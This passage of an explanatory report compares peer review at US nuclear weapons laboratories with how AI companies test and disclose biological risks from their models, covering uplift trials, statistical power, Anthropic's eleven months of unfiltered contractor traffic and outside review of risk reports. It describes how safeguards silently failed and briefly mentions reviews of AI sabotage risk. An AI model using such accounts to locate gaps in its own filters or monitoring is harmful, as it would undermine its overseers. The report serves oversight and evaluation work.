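Gusterson told Washington Monthly that if he wanted to hear what was wrong with a big Livermore project, he would ask people at Los Alamos, and vice versa. Rival laboratories are good at finding faults in each other's projects but are less likely to question a belief they share.

### Reviews since testing ended

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. The laboratories have since relied on computer simulations, smaller experiments and old test data to judge whether the weapons still work, and they review each other's conclusions much more. Each of the three weapons laboratories, including Sandia, which is responsible for the non-nuclear parts, takes part in about 800 reviews a year. About half the reviews are internal. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly half of the rest include experts from outside the weapons program.

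Every year the laboratory directors must tell the government whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether it needs to resume testing to be sure. The secretaries of energy and defense forward the directors' letters to the president, who must pass them on to Congress and is the only person who can order a test.

Before writing, the directors hear from several groups of critics. The law has required red teams since 2003. In 2008 the two design laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees them, also arranged for each director to get an independent assessment from the other laboratory.

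| Review | Who takes part | What they examine | Who responds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Experts from all three laboratories | The design team's assumptions and assessment | The design team | The laboratory director |
| Independent assessment | A team at the other design laboratory | Questions the director has chosen, using the team's own computer models | The design team | The director who asked for it |
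| Strategic Command review | Retired weapons designers and officers | The condition of deployed weapons, in less depth | The laboratories | The military commander, who writes a separate letter |
| JASON study | JASON, the panel of cleared outside scientists | Classified studies from the laboratories | The laboratories and NNSA | NNSA and Congress |

The results of an independent assessment go only to the director who requested it, and no funding depends on them. The National Academies thought this made the exchanges more constructive, since neither laboratory wins or loses. But a director who chooses the questions can leave out an awkward one. In some cases the Air Force or Navy also did not make a change that reviewers had recommended, perhaps because of the cost.

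Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two teams using the same code. Suppose each laboratory's prediction is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, both are wrong only 1 percent of the time. If half of each laboratory's errors come from a code they share, both are wrong at least 5 percent of the time, and comparing their answers will not reveal the shared errors. The National Academies reported concern about this because staff increasingly moved between the laboratories and officials were encouraging the laboratories to share codes.

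### Livermore's X-ray laser

In the early 1980s Livermore scientists were trying to use a nuclear explosion to power an X-ray laser that might destroy missiles in flight. The laser became a candidate for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program that President Reagan proposed in March 1983.

That December, after a test seemed to show that the laser worked, Teller wrote to the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the project was ready for engineering. A year later, he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, a former member of Team B, that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. He was describing a newer and far more powerful version that existed mainly in theory.

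Roy Woodruff, the senior manager responsible for the laser, drafted a correction to each letter. He wanted to tell Keyworth that many physics questions remained open, and Nitze that such a weapon was "Not impossible, but very unlikely". According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the corrections, and Woodruff did not send them.

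Los Alamos scientists had meanwhile begun to doubt the measurements. In August 1984 they added a laser experiment to one of their own nuclear tests, measured the output differently, and found little or no sign that the laser was working. A senior Los Alamos official wrote to Livermore that he doubted anyone had demonstrated an X-ray laser.

The explosion could heat part of Livermore's measuring instrument and make it glow, and this glow would register as laser light. George Maenchen, a Livermore physicist, had raised the same problem inside the laboratory. As a hypothetical example, if the instrument read 100 units and 90 came from its own glow, the laser would be only a tenth as powerful as it seemed. Repeating the test with the same instrument would have given much the same wrong answer. Los Alamos scientists could expose the problem because they had their own nuclear tests and a different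 way to measure.

Livermore was slow to correct its claims. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed the CIA's director, William Casey, using results that the laboratory later found were wrong. Livermore scientists presented results to the missile defense office in June and brought revised figures in July, according to GAO's *SDI Program* (1986). That was nearly a year after the Los Alamos test.

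The public learned of the problem from a newspaper that November. The Los Angeles Times' *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test* reported that the members had asked the Pentagon to delay a $30 million test until the laboratory fixed the measurements. The Pentagon refused. The Department of Energy also wanted to speed up the research, saying that the United States had to do the work itself to learn what a Soviet laser might achieve. Officials had a similar reason for Clear Vision more than a decade later.

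GAO confirmed in 1986 that some measurements had been inaccurate, but it found no "design flaw" in the instruments and no need to have delayed the test. It said it could not explain its reasons in an unclassified report. GAO interviewed the critics the newspaper had named and found that they were participants or official reviewers who generally supported the research. None doubted that Livermore had produced some laser light. The National Academies wrote in 2015 that Los Alamos had shown the concept to be infeasible. Both accounts could be right, since a laser can work and still be too weak to use as a weapon, but the data on how weak it was are not public.

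### What happened to the critics

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985. He ended up in a windowless office that he called "Gorky West", after the city to which the Soviet government exiled dissidents. In April 1987 he filed a grievance accusing Batzel of retaliation.

The Department of Energy had two physicists investigate Woodruff's claims about Teller and Wood. One had been president of Sandia, and the other had helped found Livermore and later directed it. They concluded that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken only for themselves, and that Batzel had acted within his authority. Officials who had received Teller and Wood's claims said they did not feel misled.

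GAO's 1988 report also weakened Woodruff's case. Less than a month after Teller's first letter, Woodruff had sent Keyworth and other officials a memorandum describing two of the three disputed measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He had also mentioned the more powerful laser in presentations. But he wrote in the memorandum that scientists needed more experiments to judge whether a weapon was feasible, whereas Teller had said the project was ready for engineering.

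GAO compared Teller's and Wood's statements with those of the laboratory's managers, including Woodruff, but did not try to determine whether either side was correct. Its report could therefore show that the managers had also been optimistic, but not that the optimism was justified. A congressman called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. GAO declined, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

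Batzel had a reasonable argument for stopping the first correction. Keyworth was a physicist who had been following the project and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist". That argument did not apply to Nitze, who was not a scientist. Batzel objected to the second letter because it discussed budgets, and he suggested that Woodruff speak to Nitze in person. Woodruff did so for about two hours but left nothing in writing. He was never able to present his views to Casey or to Reagan's national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller.

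Secrecy rules could favor the optimists. In 1985 Wood published impressive figures for another Livermore laser in a letter to the Wall Street Journal. Andrew Sessler, a physicist who worked on that laser, complained to Batzel that security restrictions had kept his group from publishing its results. The Los Angeles Times article *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* reported that several informed people thought Wood's figures were exaggerated but could not legally disclose the correct ones.

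In 1988 the energy secretary, John Herrington, said he favored free expression within the laboratory but that scientists should not take damaging disputes to the public. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. Woodruff had already raised his objections inside the lab, but its director had kept the written ones from the officials who needed them. GAO published its account three and a half years after Teller wrote to Nitze.

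### How long plutonium lasts

Los Alamos and Livermore handled a later disagreement much better. The plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, known as pits, change as they age. If pits wear out within a few decades, the United States must soon replace thousands of them. The laboratories disagreed about how serious the problem was, and in 1997 they began a joint study. Someone who had worked with nuclear fuel but never with weapons suggested an approach that both laboratories adopted.

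In 2006 the two laboratories announced that plutonium pits should last at least 85 years, up from an earlier estimate of 45 to 60, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress had required an outside review, so JASON examined the laboratories' assessment before they finished it. JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) explained that the laboratories had already proposed remedies for the other types or begun to apply them. The studies stayed classified, but their main conclusion was made public.

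This review had advantages over the X-ray laser dispute. Both laboratories did experiments on the same question from the start, and outsiders saw the work before it was final. The results went to Congress, so no laboratory director could withhold them from the people who would use them.

Some experts doubt that the laboratories really agreed. Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium specialist and former director of Los Alamos, says in Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* that scientists at the two laboratories were pressured to reach a consensus that JASON could review, and left important questions unresolved. He also blames JASON's conclusion for a "dramatic decline" in research on plutonium aging. If he is right, the outside review weakened the laboratories' check on each other, because JASON saw a joint position instead of their disagreement.

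How long pits last also affects budgets. Under a plan adopted in 2018, Los Alamos is to make 30 new pits a year and a plant in South Carolina another 50. A Los Alamos director who disputes the long lifetimes may be right, but he also has an interest in the answer. In 2019 JASON sent NNSA a two-page assessment urging the agency to restore pit production "expeditiously", and NNSA forwarded the assessment to Congress with written responses from both laboratories.

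Another full JASON study, completed in 2026, found that pits are aging slowly, although NNSA began to see some effects in 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) warns that some statistical analyses of old data are "difficult, and risky" because the original experiments were not designed to answer these questions, and it calls for rigorous external review of those analyses. The evidence still favors long lifetimes, but no American pit is yet 85 years old, so direct observation has not confirmed the 2006 estimate.

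### The National Academies' study

The National Academies committee judged the laboratories' peer review "healthy and robust" in 2015. It also found that, outside their most formal reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules about when to hold a review, whom to invite or what to do with the findings. Sandia had such rules but seldom followed its own advice to invite outsiders. In one case, a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety system that Sandia's internal reviewers had missed.

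The committee looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear examples. This is limited evidence that peer review works, because the laboratories supplied many of the examples and, without nuclear tests, an error that every reviewer missed might never come to light. The committee also found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course. It thought this was partly because the scientists were usually right, and partly because designers often find their own mistakes when they recalculate everything before a review. Counting only the errors that reviewers report would therefore understate the benefit of review.

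The committee was more worried about design competition. The laboratories had held no full competition since 1992, and the committee expected that in about a decade no one on their staff would have hands-on experience of designing or testing a weapon. Few of today's reviewers can therefore have seen a test prove their own prediction wrong.

In the 2000s the laboratories had competed on paper to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting that included Pentagon and NNSA officials. Both designs improved, but the public criticism caused resentment that the committee still found years later. Congress canceled the program. The National Academies recommended that rivals first criticize each other's work privately and have time to answer. That would spare scientists some embarrassment, but the X-ray laser dispute shows the risk of keeping criticism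 private, so any objections that remain after the private stage need to reach the officials who will decide.

### A second laboratory for biological threats

A permanent rival is expensive because it needs its own specialists, computers and experimental equipment. The National Academies thought the benefits of independent teams probably outweighed the cost. In 1996 and 1997 two complete teams separately reassessed one warhead, but the weapons laboratories then replaced this method with smaller reviews that they considered less cumbersome.

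A biological version could be much smaller, because a second group could check only the findings that costly decisions depend on instead of repeating all of the Fort Detrick center's work. Staffing the group might be harder than funding it, since few biologists have security clearances.

The second group would also have to be independent in practice. The University of California managed both Los Alamos and Livermore during the X-ray laser dispute. In 2006 and 2007, consortia that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over the two laboratories. Gusterson later argued that the new managers discouraged scientists from raising concerns that might affect management bonuses. Two biodefense laboratories that share a contractor, funding office and intelligence reports could easily make the same mistake.

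Rival laboratories may also go easy on each other if each expects the other to review its work later. The public record contains no clear case of Los Alamos and Livermore doing this, and the Los Alamos letter about the X-ray laser was blunt. But two groups that depend on one agency for money have less reason to criticize a threat assessment that brings funding to both.

The greatest disadvantage of biological threat assessment, compared with nuclear weapons design, is the lack of test data. Livermore's designers learned from tests in 1953 that their first ideas did not work, and scientists still use the results of more than a thousand explosions to check their models. A second biodefense laboratory could repeat a measurement and find a faulty instrument, but it could not run an experiment to learn whether a group will attempt an attack or how many people would die in a real one. If two laboratories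 disagreed about such a question, officials would know that at least one was wrong, but the two could also agree and both be wrong for decades, because no test would reveal the error.

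## Errors found in AI companies' biological risk findings

An AI company can test by experiment whether its model helps people with biology, which is one part of a biological threat assessment. The results can mislead because some tests are too easy or involve too few people, and because companies keep many of the details confidential. A company must also judge whether its safeguards would stop a dangerous user, and outsiders have even less evidence about that. Critics have found several mistakes in the testing by reading what companies and researchers published. But no outsider seems to have noticed an eleven-month failure of safeguards at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, before Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026.

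### From test scores to a decision

Companies usually start with question sets that software can grade. One of the hardest is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work with viruses. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94 percent of such experts, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. A model that fails these questions probably adds little danger, but a high score is harder to interpret because a person who can get correct answers from a model may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

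In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it would be. They can follow up on a vague answer, which an automatic test can't, but their verdicts are partly subjective. In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups do. Of the three methods, only this one measures uplift directly.

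Managers then compare the evidence with a threshold in the company's safety policy. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help them that much, and it called the decision precautionary.

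| Evidence | What companies usually publish | What they usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Scores, often beside those of human experts | Private questions, and how hard testers tried to get the model's best answers |
| Expert red-teaming | A summary of the experts' impressions | The conversations and often the experts' identities |
| Controlled studies | Average scores or a ratio between the groups | The exact tasks and the scoring rules |
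| Threshold decision | The threshold, the conclusion and the main reasons | Sensitive passages and most of the internal argument |

A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers. By August 2026 it covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic said its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have met the old one.

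### A score of 125 percent

Ho and Berg examined the public reports of eight AI companies in June 2025. One of their examples was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported that the group with only internet access scored 25 percent and said that a fivefold increase would indicate significant additional risk. That would require a score of 125 percent, which no model could have reached if the scale stopped at 100. Anthropic's report did not state the maximum score.

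*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports a measured increase of 2.53-fold for Opus 4. On a baseline of 25 percent, that is a score of about 63 percent. The model may therefore have been most of the way to a perfect score, but a reader who saw only the 2.53 and the threshold of 5 might think it was about halfway to a dangerous level.

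Ho and Berg doubted that the fear of spreading dangerous information explained every omission by companies, because some missing details, such as the maximum score on a grading scale, would not help an attacker. They pointed out that companies have a reason to test too little or understate what they find, since a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay.

Ho and Berg also thought the tests neglected two physical obstacles: skills that people learn only by doing the work, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Kathleen Vogel made a similar complaint about government assessments of weapons programs. Ho and Berg still thought that the tests made the danger plausible, without providing strong evidence for it, and that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards.

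### Why small studies mislead

In early 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published one of the two studies that shaped the first public debate. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all internet access, and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. Graders used a ten-point scale to score their answers to questions about creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy averaged 0.88 points higher and the students' 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that the differences were not statistically significant. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had applied a strict correction for making many comparisons, and that the overall gain in accuracy would have been significant without it.

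For RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 15 small teams plan attacks, some with a chatbot and the internet and some with the internet alone. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time. RAND's teams used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, whereas OpenAI gave its experts a research version with fewer restrictions. RAND was therefore measuring the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies.

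A small study can easily miss a large effect, so a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out an effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A laboratory pilot study from December 2025 shows how low power can be.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people in the AI group and one in the other group succeeded on the first attempt.

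Suppose those proportions are accurate and AI raises the success rate from 20 to 60 percent. With five people in each group, the result is significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the successes split five to none, five to one, or four to none.

- The AI group has five successes with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078, and four with probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259.
- The internet group has no successes with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, and one with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.410.
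- The study's power is 0.078 × (0.328 + 0.410) + 0.259 × 0.328, or about 14 percent.

Even if AI tripled the success rate, 86 percent of such studies would show no significant difference. Raising statistical power to 80 percent would take nearly 30 people in each group, and many more if the effect were smaller.

Romero-Severson and colleagues said that their study was too small for a significant result, and they thought researchers would learn more by watching where people got stuck. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. The paper also appears to contain an error, because it reports that one person in the internet group succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, but gives the total as three of five. Readers can notice this because the paper reports each attempt separately, and they could not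 have done so if a company had published only "60 percent against 80 percent".

A model developer made a more serious mistake in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant's score was an outlier, but still concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift". The trial was too small to support that conclusion. Comparing the two models with each other also couldn't show whether either one helped, because they would score the same if both helped a great deal or if neither helped at all.

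### The large laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run for the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' biological filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the work began, so they could not choose a more favorable one afterwards.

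| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one in cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

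This trial was underpowered too, despite its size. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 outside forecasters, including biosecurity experts and virologists. The forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent, which was also too high. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It did provide good evidence against a very large effect, which the small studies could not.

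*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio that partly contradicts one explanation for the result, that novices lacked practical skill and no chatbot could supply it. The researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several things and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56).

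Bad advice from the models was part of the cause. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this, so the reanalysis corrects how much it mattered. Whether people failed because of bad advice or a lack of practical skill matters for predicting what happens next. A lack of skill might persist however good the models become, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. SecureBio had a position to defend, since it had already published an article calling the practical-skill barrier a myth, and some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed anyway. Still, anyone with access to the notebooks could repeat the count.

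Other evidence points to more uplift. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Readers can't tell from that statement alone how many would have succeeded without AI.

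In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), an experiment done entirely on computers, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper calls them "4.16× more accurate", but 17 is about 3.4 times 5. The figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of the percentages. The gain is large either way, but the 4.16 and the 1.4 from Active Site's trial are different statistics for different tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different types of study.

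Laboratory trials also take too long to guide most releases. Hong and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025 and published their results in February 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, recommends running a new trial about every six months to check how useful the faster tests are. Even then, companies would have to decide whether to release most new models before a trial had finished.

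### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic already assumes that several of its most capable models could significantly help people with basic training to produce known weapons, and it applies safeguards accordingly. It now tests whether a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed that threshold, but they criticized the evidence, partly because Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on the judgment of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten in all and only three for chemical weapons. A panel of three could easily miss a dangerous ability that only a few specialists would recognize.

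The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too few resources to show its full ability. In one automated test of biological design, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The model got two hours of computing tools and a million tokens (the small units of text that models process), worth about $50 at list prices. Based on what Anthropic pays scientists, the reviewers estimated that the humans' time was worth two to ten times as much. Money is a crude way to compare a person with a model, so this doesn't prove that the test was unfair. But Anthropic could settle the question cheaply by repeating the test with larger allowances and publishing whether the score kept rising.

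Their third complaint was that no outside organization appeared to have checked the chemical and biological findings. Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to assess other risks, such as its ability to act on its own. The reviewers wanted someone to see the confidential biological evidence and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had done for one of the company's risk reports. Without that, the reviewers could agree only that Anthropic's public argument made sense.

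### Eleven months without filters

A company that measures its model accurately can still misjudge the risk if it is wrong about its safeguards. Suppose filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests wherever they run, but don't run on 2 percent of the traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, the share that gets through is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02, or about 3 percent. Someone who tested only the filters would report 1 percent, and repeating the test would not reveal the unfiltered traffic.

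In May 2025, Anthropic began to deploy models with filters designed to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

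Anthropic published its first company-wide assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in February, while the filters were still off. The report listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the safeguards ("classifier guards" are the filters). But thousands of contractors had such an exemption by accident. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The company later admitted that the report had not considered the platforms these contractors used as a source of risk. An outside expert who read the report could have questioned the strength of the filters but had no way to know that they were missing from a whole category of traffic.

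Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second risk report, on August 14, 2026. The detailed account in The Next Web explains how the company investigated but not what first made it look. (An outside tip in April 2026 did expose a separate failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors gained unauthorized access to models, including one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic says it contained that incident within 90 minutes of learning of it.)

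The raw conversations had survived, so Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises that deliberately tested the models' defenses. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

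That is reassuring, but the search had limits. If Sonnet 5 failed to recognize a dangerous conversation, nobody read it. The random sample was also small. If 30 of the 378 transcripts from the exercises had contained real misuse, a sample of 30 would have missed them all about 8 percent of the time. An outside reviewer would want to know how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 found when Anthropic planted some as a test.

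In August, Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, from "very low but not negligible" to low, and it rated the current risk low as well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, that neither term seems to have a strict definition. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk was twice or 20 times as high as it had said. Sherman Kent's colleagues had the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility" in 1951.

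For new types of weapons, Anthropic did publish numbers. By Mowshowitz's account, it put the chance that a given group attempts to develop one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives between 0.0005 and 0.2 percent per group. The overall range he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times as high at both ends, which suggests that Anthropic assumed about ten groups. Mowshowitz thought the estimated chance of use was far too low, especially for accidental releases. He may be wrong, but he could say which number he disputed and why, which he could not have done if Anthropic had only rated the risk "low".

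Anthropic wrote that the failure indicated "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is sensible and applies to other companies too. Scientists can often find a measurement error by examining the method or repeating the study, but finding an error like this one requires access to the company's systems to trace where the safeguards actually run.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

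In mid-2025 Anthropic disclosed more about its biological testing than OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations in its report on Claude Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was even less comprehensive. Question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Four other companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, had published no evidence that they tested for biological risk.

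OpenAI and Google DeepMind have continued to publish results with new models. OpenAI's 2026 reports give its models' scores beside those of human experts. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, scored 43.8 percent on a test of finding faults in laboratory protocols, compared with 54 percent for experts. Google DeepMind issues a separate report on dangerous capabilities for some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders can compare the companies' models on public questions that both companies use, but seldom on private tests, because each company designs its own.

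Reports of real misuse could eventually supply some of the missing ground truth. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of people abusing its models and tries to judge how much AI added to their speed, scale and depth. These cases involve real attackers instead of volunteers, but they have no comparison group, and a company can describe only the misuse it detects. Anthropic would have detected very little on the contractor platforms during the eleven months without logging.

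The companies differ most in what they disclose about failed safeguards. According to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable to its August disclosure. Their safeguards may have worked, or they may have kept failures private or not looked for them. Judged by the number of published failures, Anthropic's safeguards would rank as the worst of the three companies', but that number may mostly reflect how hard each company searched and how much it was willing to admit.

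## Designing checks for confidential AI biological evaluations

A company that won't publish its biological evidence can still show it to outsiders who agree to protect it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out a procedure for this. Anthropic calls outside review of its risk reports an experiment because no well-established organizations or methods exist for it.

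### Who sees Anthropic's full report

Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its specialists write a draft, which colleagues criticize. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy, then approve the report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The public version may leave out trade secrets, private information and anything that could help someone cause harm. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to explain each one briefly.

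A full external review has four steps:

1. Anthropic chooses reviewers who know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead. It consults the board, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organization, the people who do the work and their superiors may have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there.
2. Within a week of giving the report to the board and the trust, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Fear of a leak is not a sufficient reason.
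3. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where they disagree, and how the company could reduce the risk.
4. The reviewers also judge the redactions without revealing them. They state whether they accept Anthropic's reasons, and whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements with the report.

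Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Such publication would have helped readers of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, who couldn't tell whether the faults that cleared experts found had changed the secret ranking. However, the review begins only after Anthropic's executives have approved the report, so a reviewer who finds a biological error is correcting a decision the company has already made.

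At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. Until July, all staff with ordinary internal access received it. Anthropic changed the rule to restrict some highly sensitive information as the company grew, and the rest of the staff now get a version with minimal redactions. In a hypothetical company of 4,000 employees, suppose five know about a fault in its safeguards. If 200 employees chosen at random read the report, the chance that at least one of the five is among them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A company can raise that chance by choosing readers from every team that runs a safeguard.

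### When Anthropic must ask for a review

The policy requires external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version can't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The scaling officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

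Anthropic's policy never requires an outside review because of biological danger alone. If a model helped people make weapons but had not crossed the threshold for AI research, Anthropic could redact most of the biological evidence without being required to get an outside review. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review of any report or section, but according to The Next Web it had not done so by August.

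Anthropic may since have met the first condition. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, it stated that it had reached the AI research threshold, based on the progress it expected. If its next report is significantly redacted, the policy would then require a full review. At least one reviewer must see every section, so a threshold unrelated to biology would lead to an outside check of the biological evidence.

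### METR's trial reviews

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Its reviews concern the danger that AI models will sabotage their developers' work or rapidly accelerate AI research. They don't cover biology, but they show how this kind of review works in practice.

In the October 2025 pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of a report, then asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times, and METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that took account of Anthropic's changes, and explained the differences. This left a public record of what had been wrong, whereas in most confidential reviews the author fixes mistakes without readers ever learning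 of them.

METR did the same for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and was more critical. It found that the section did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The section relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly designed questions, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

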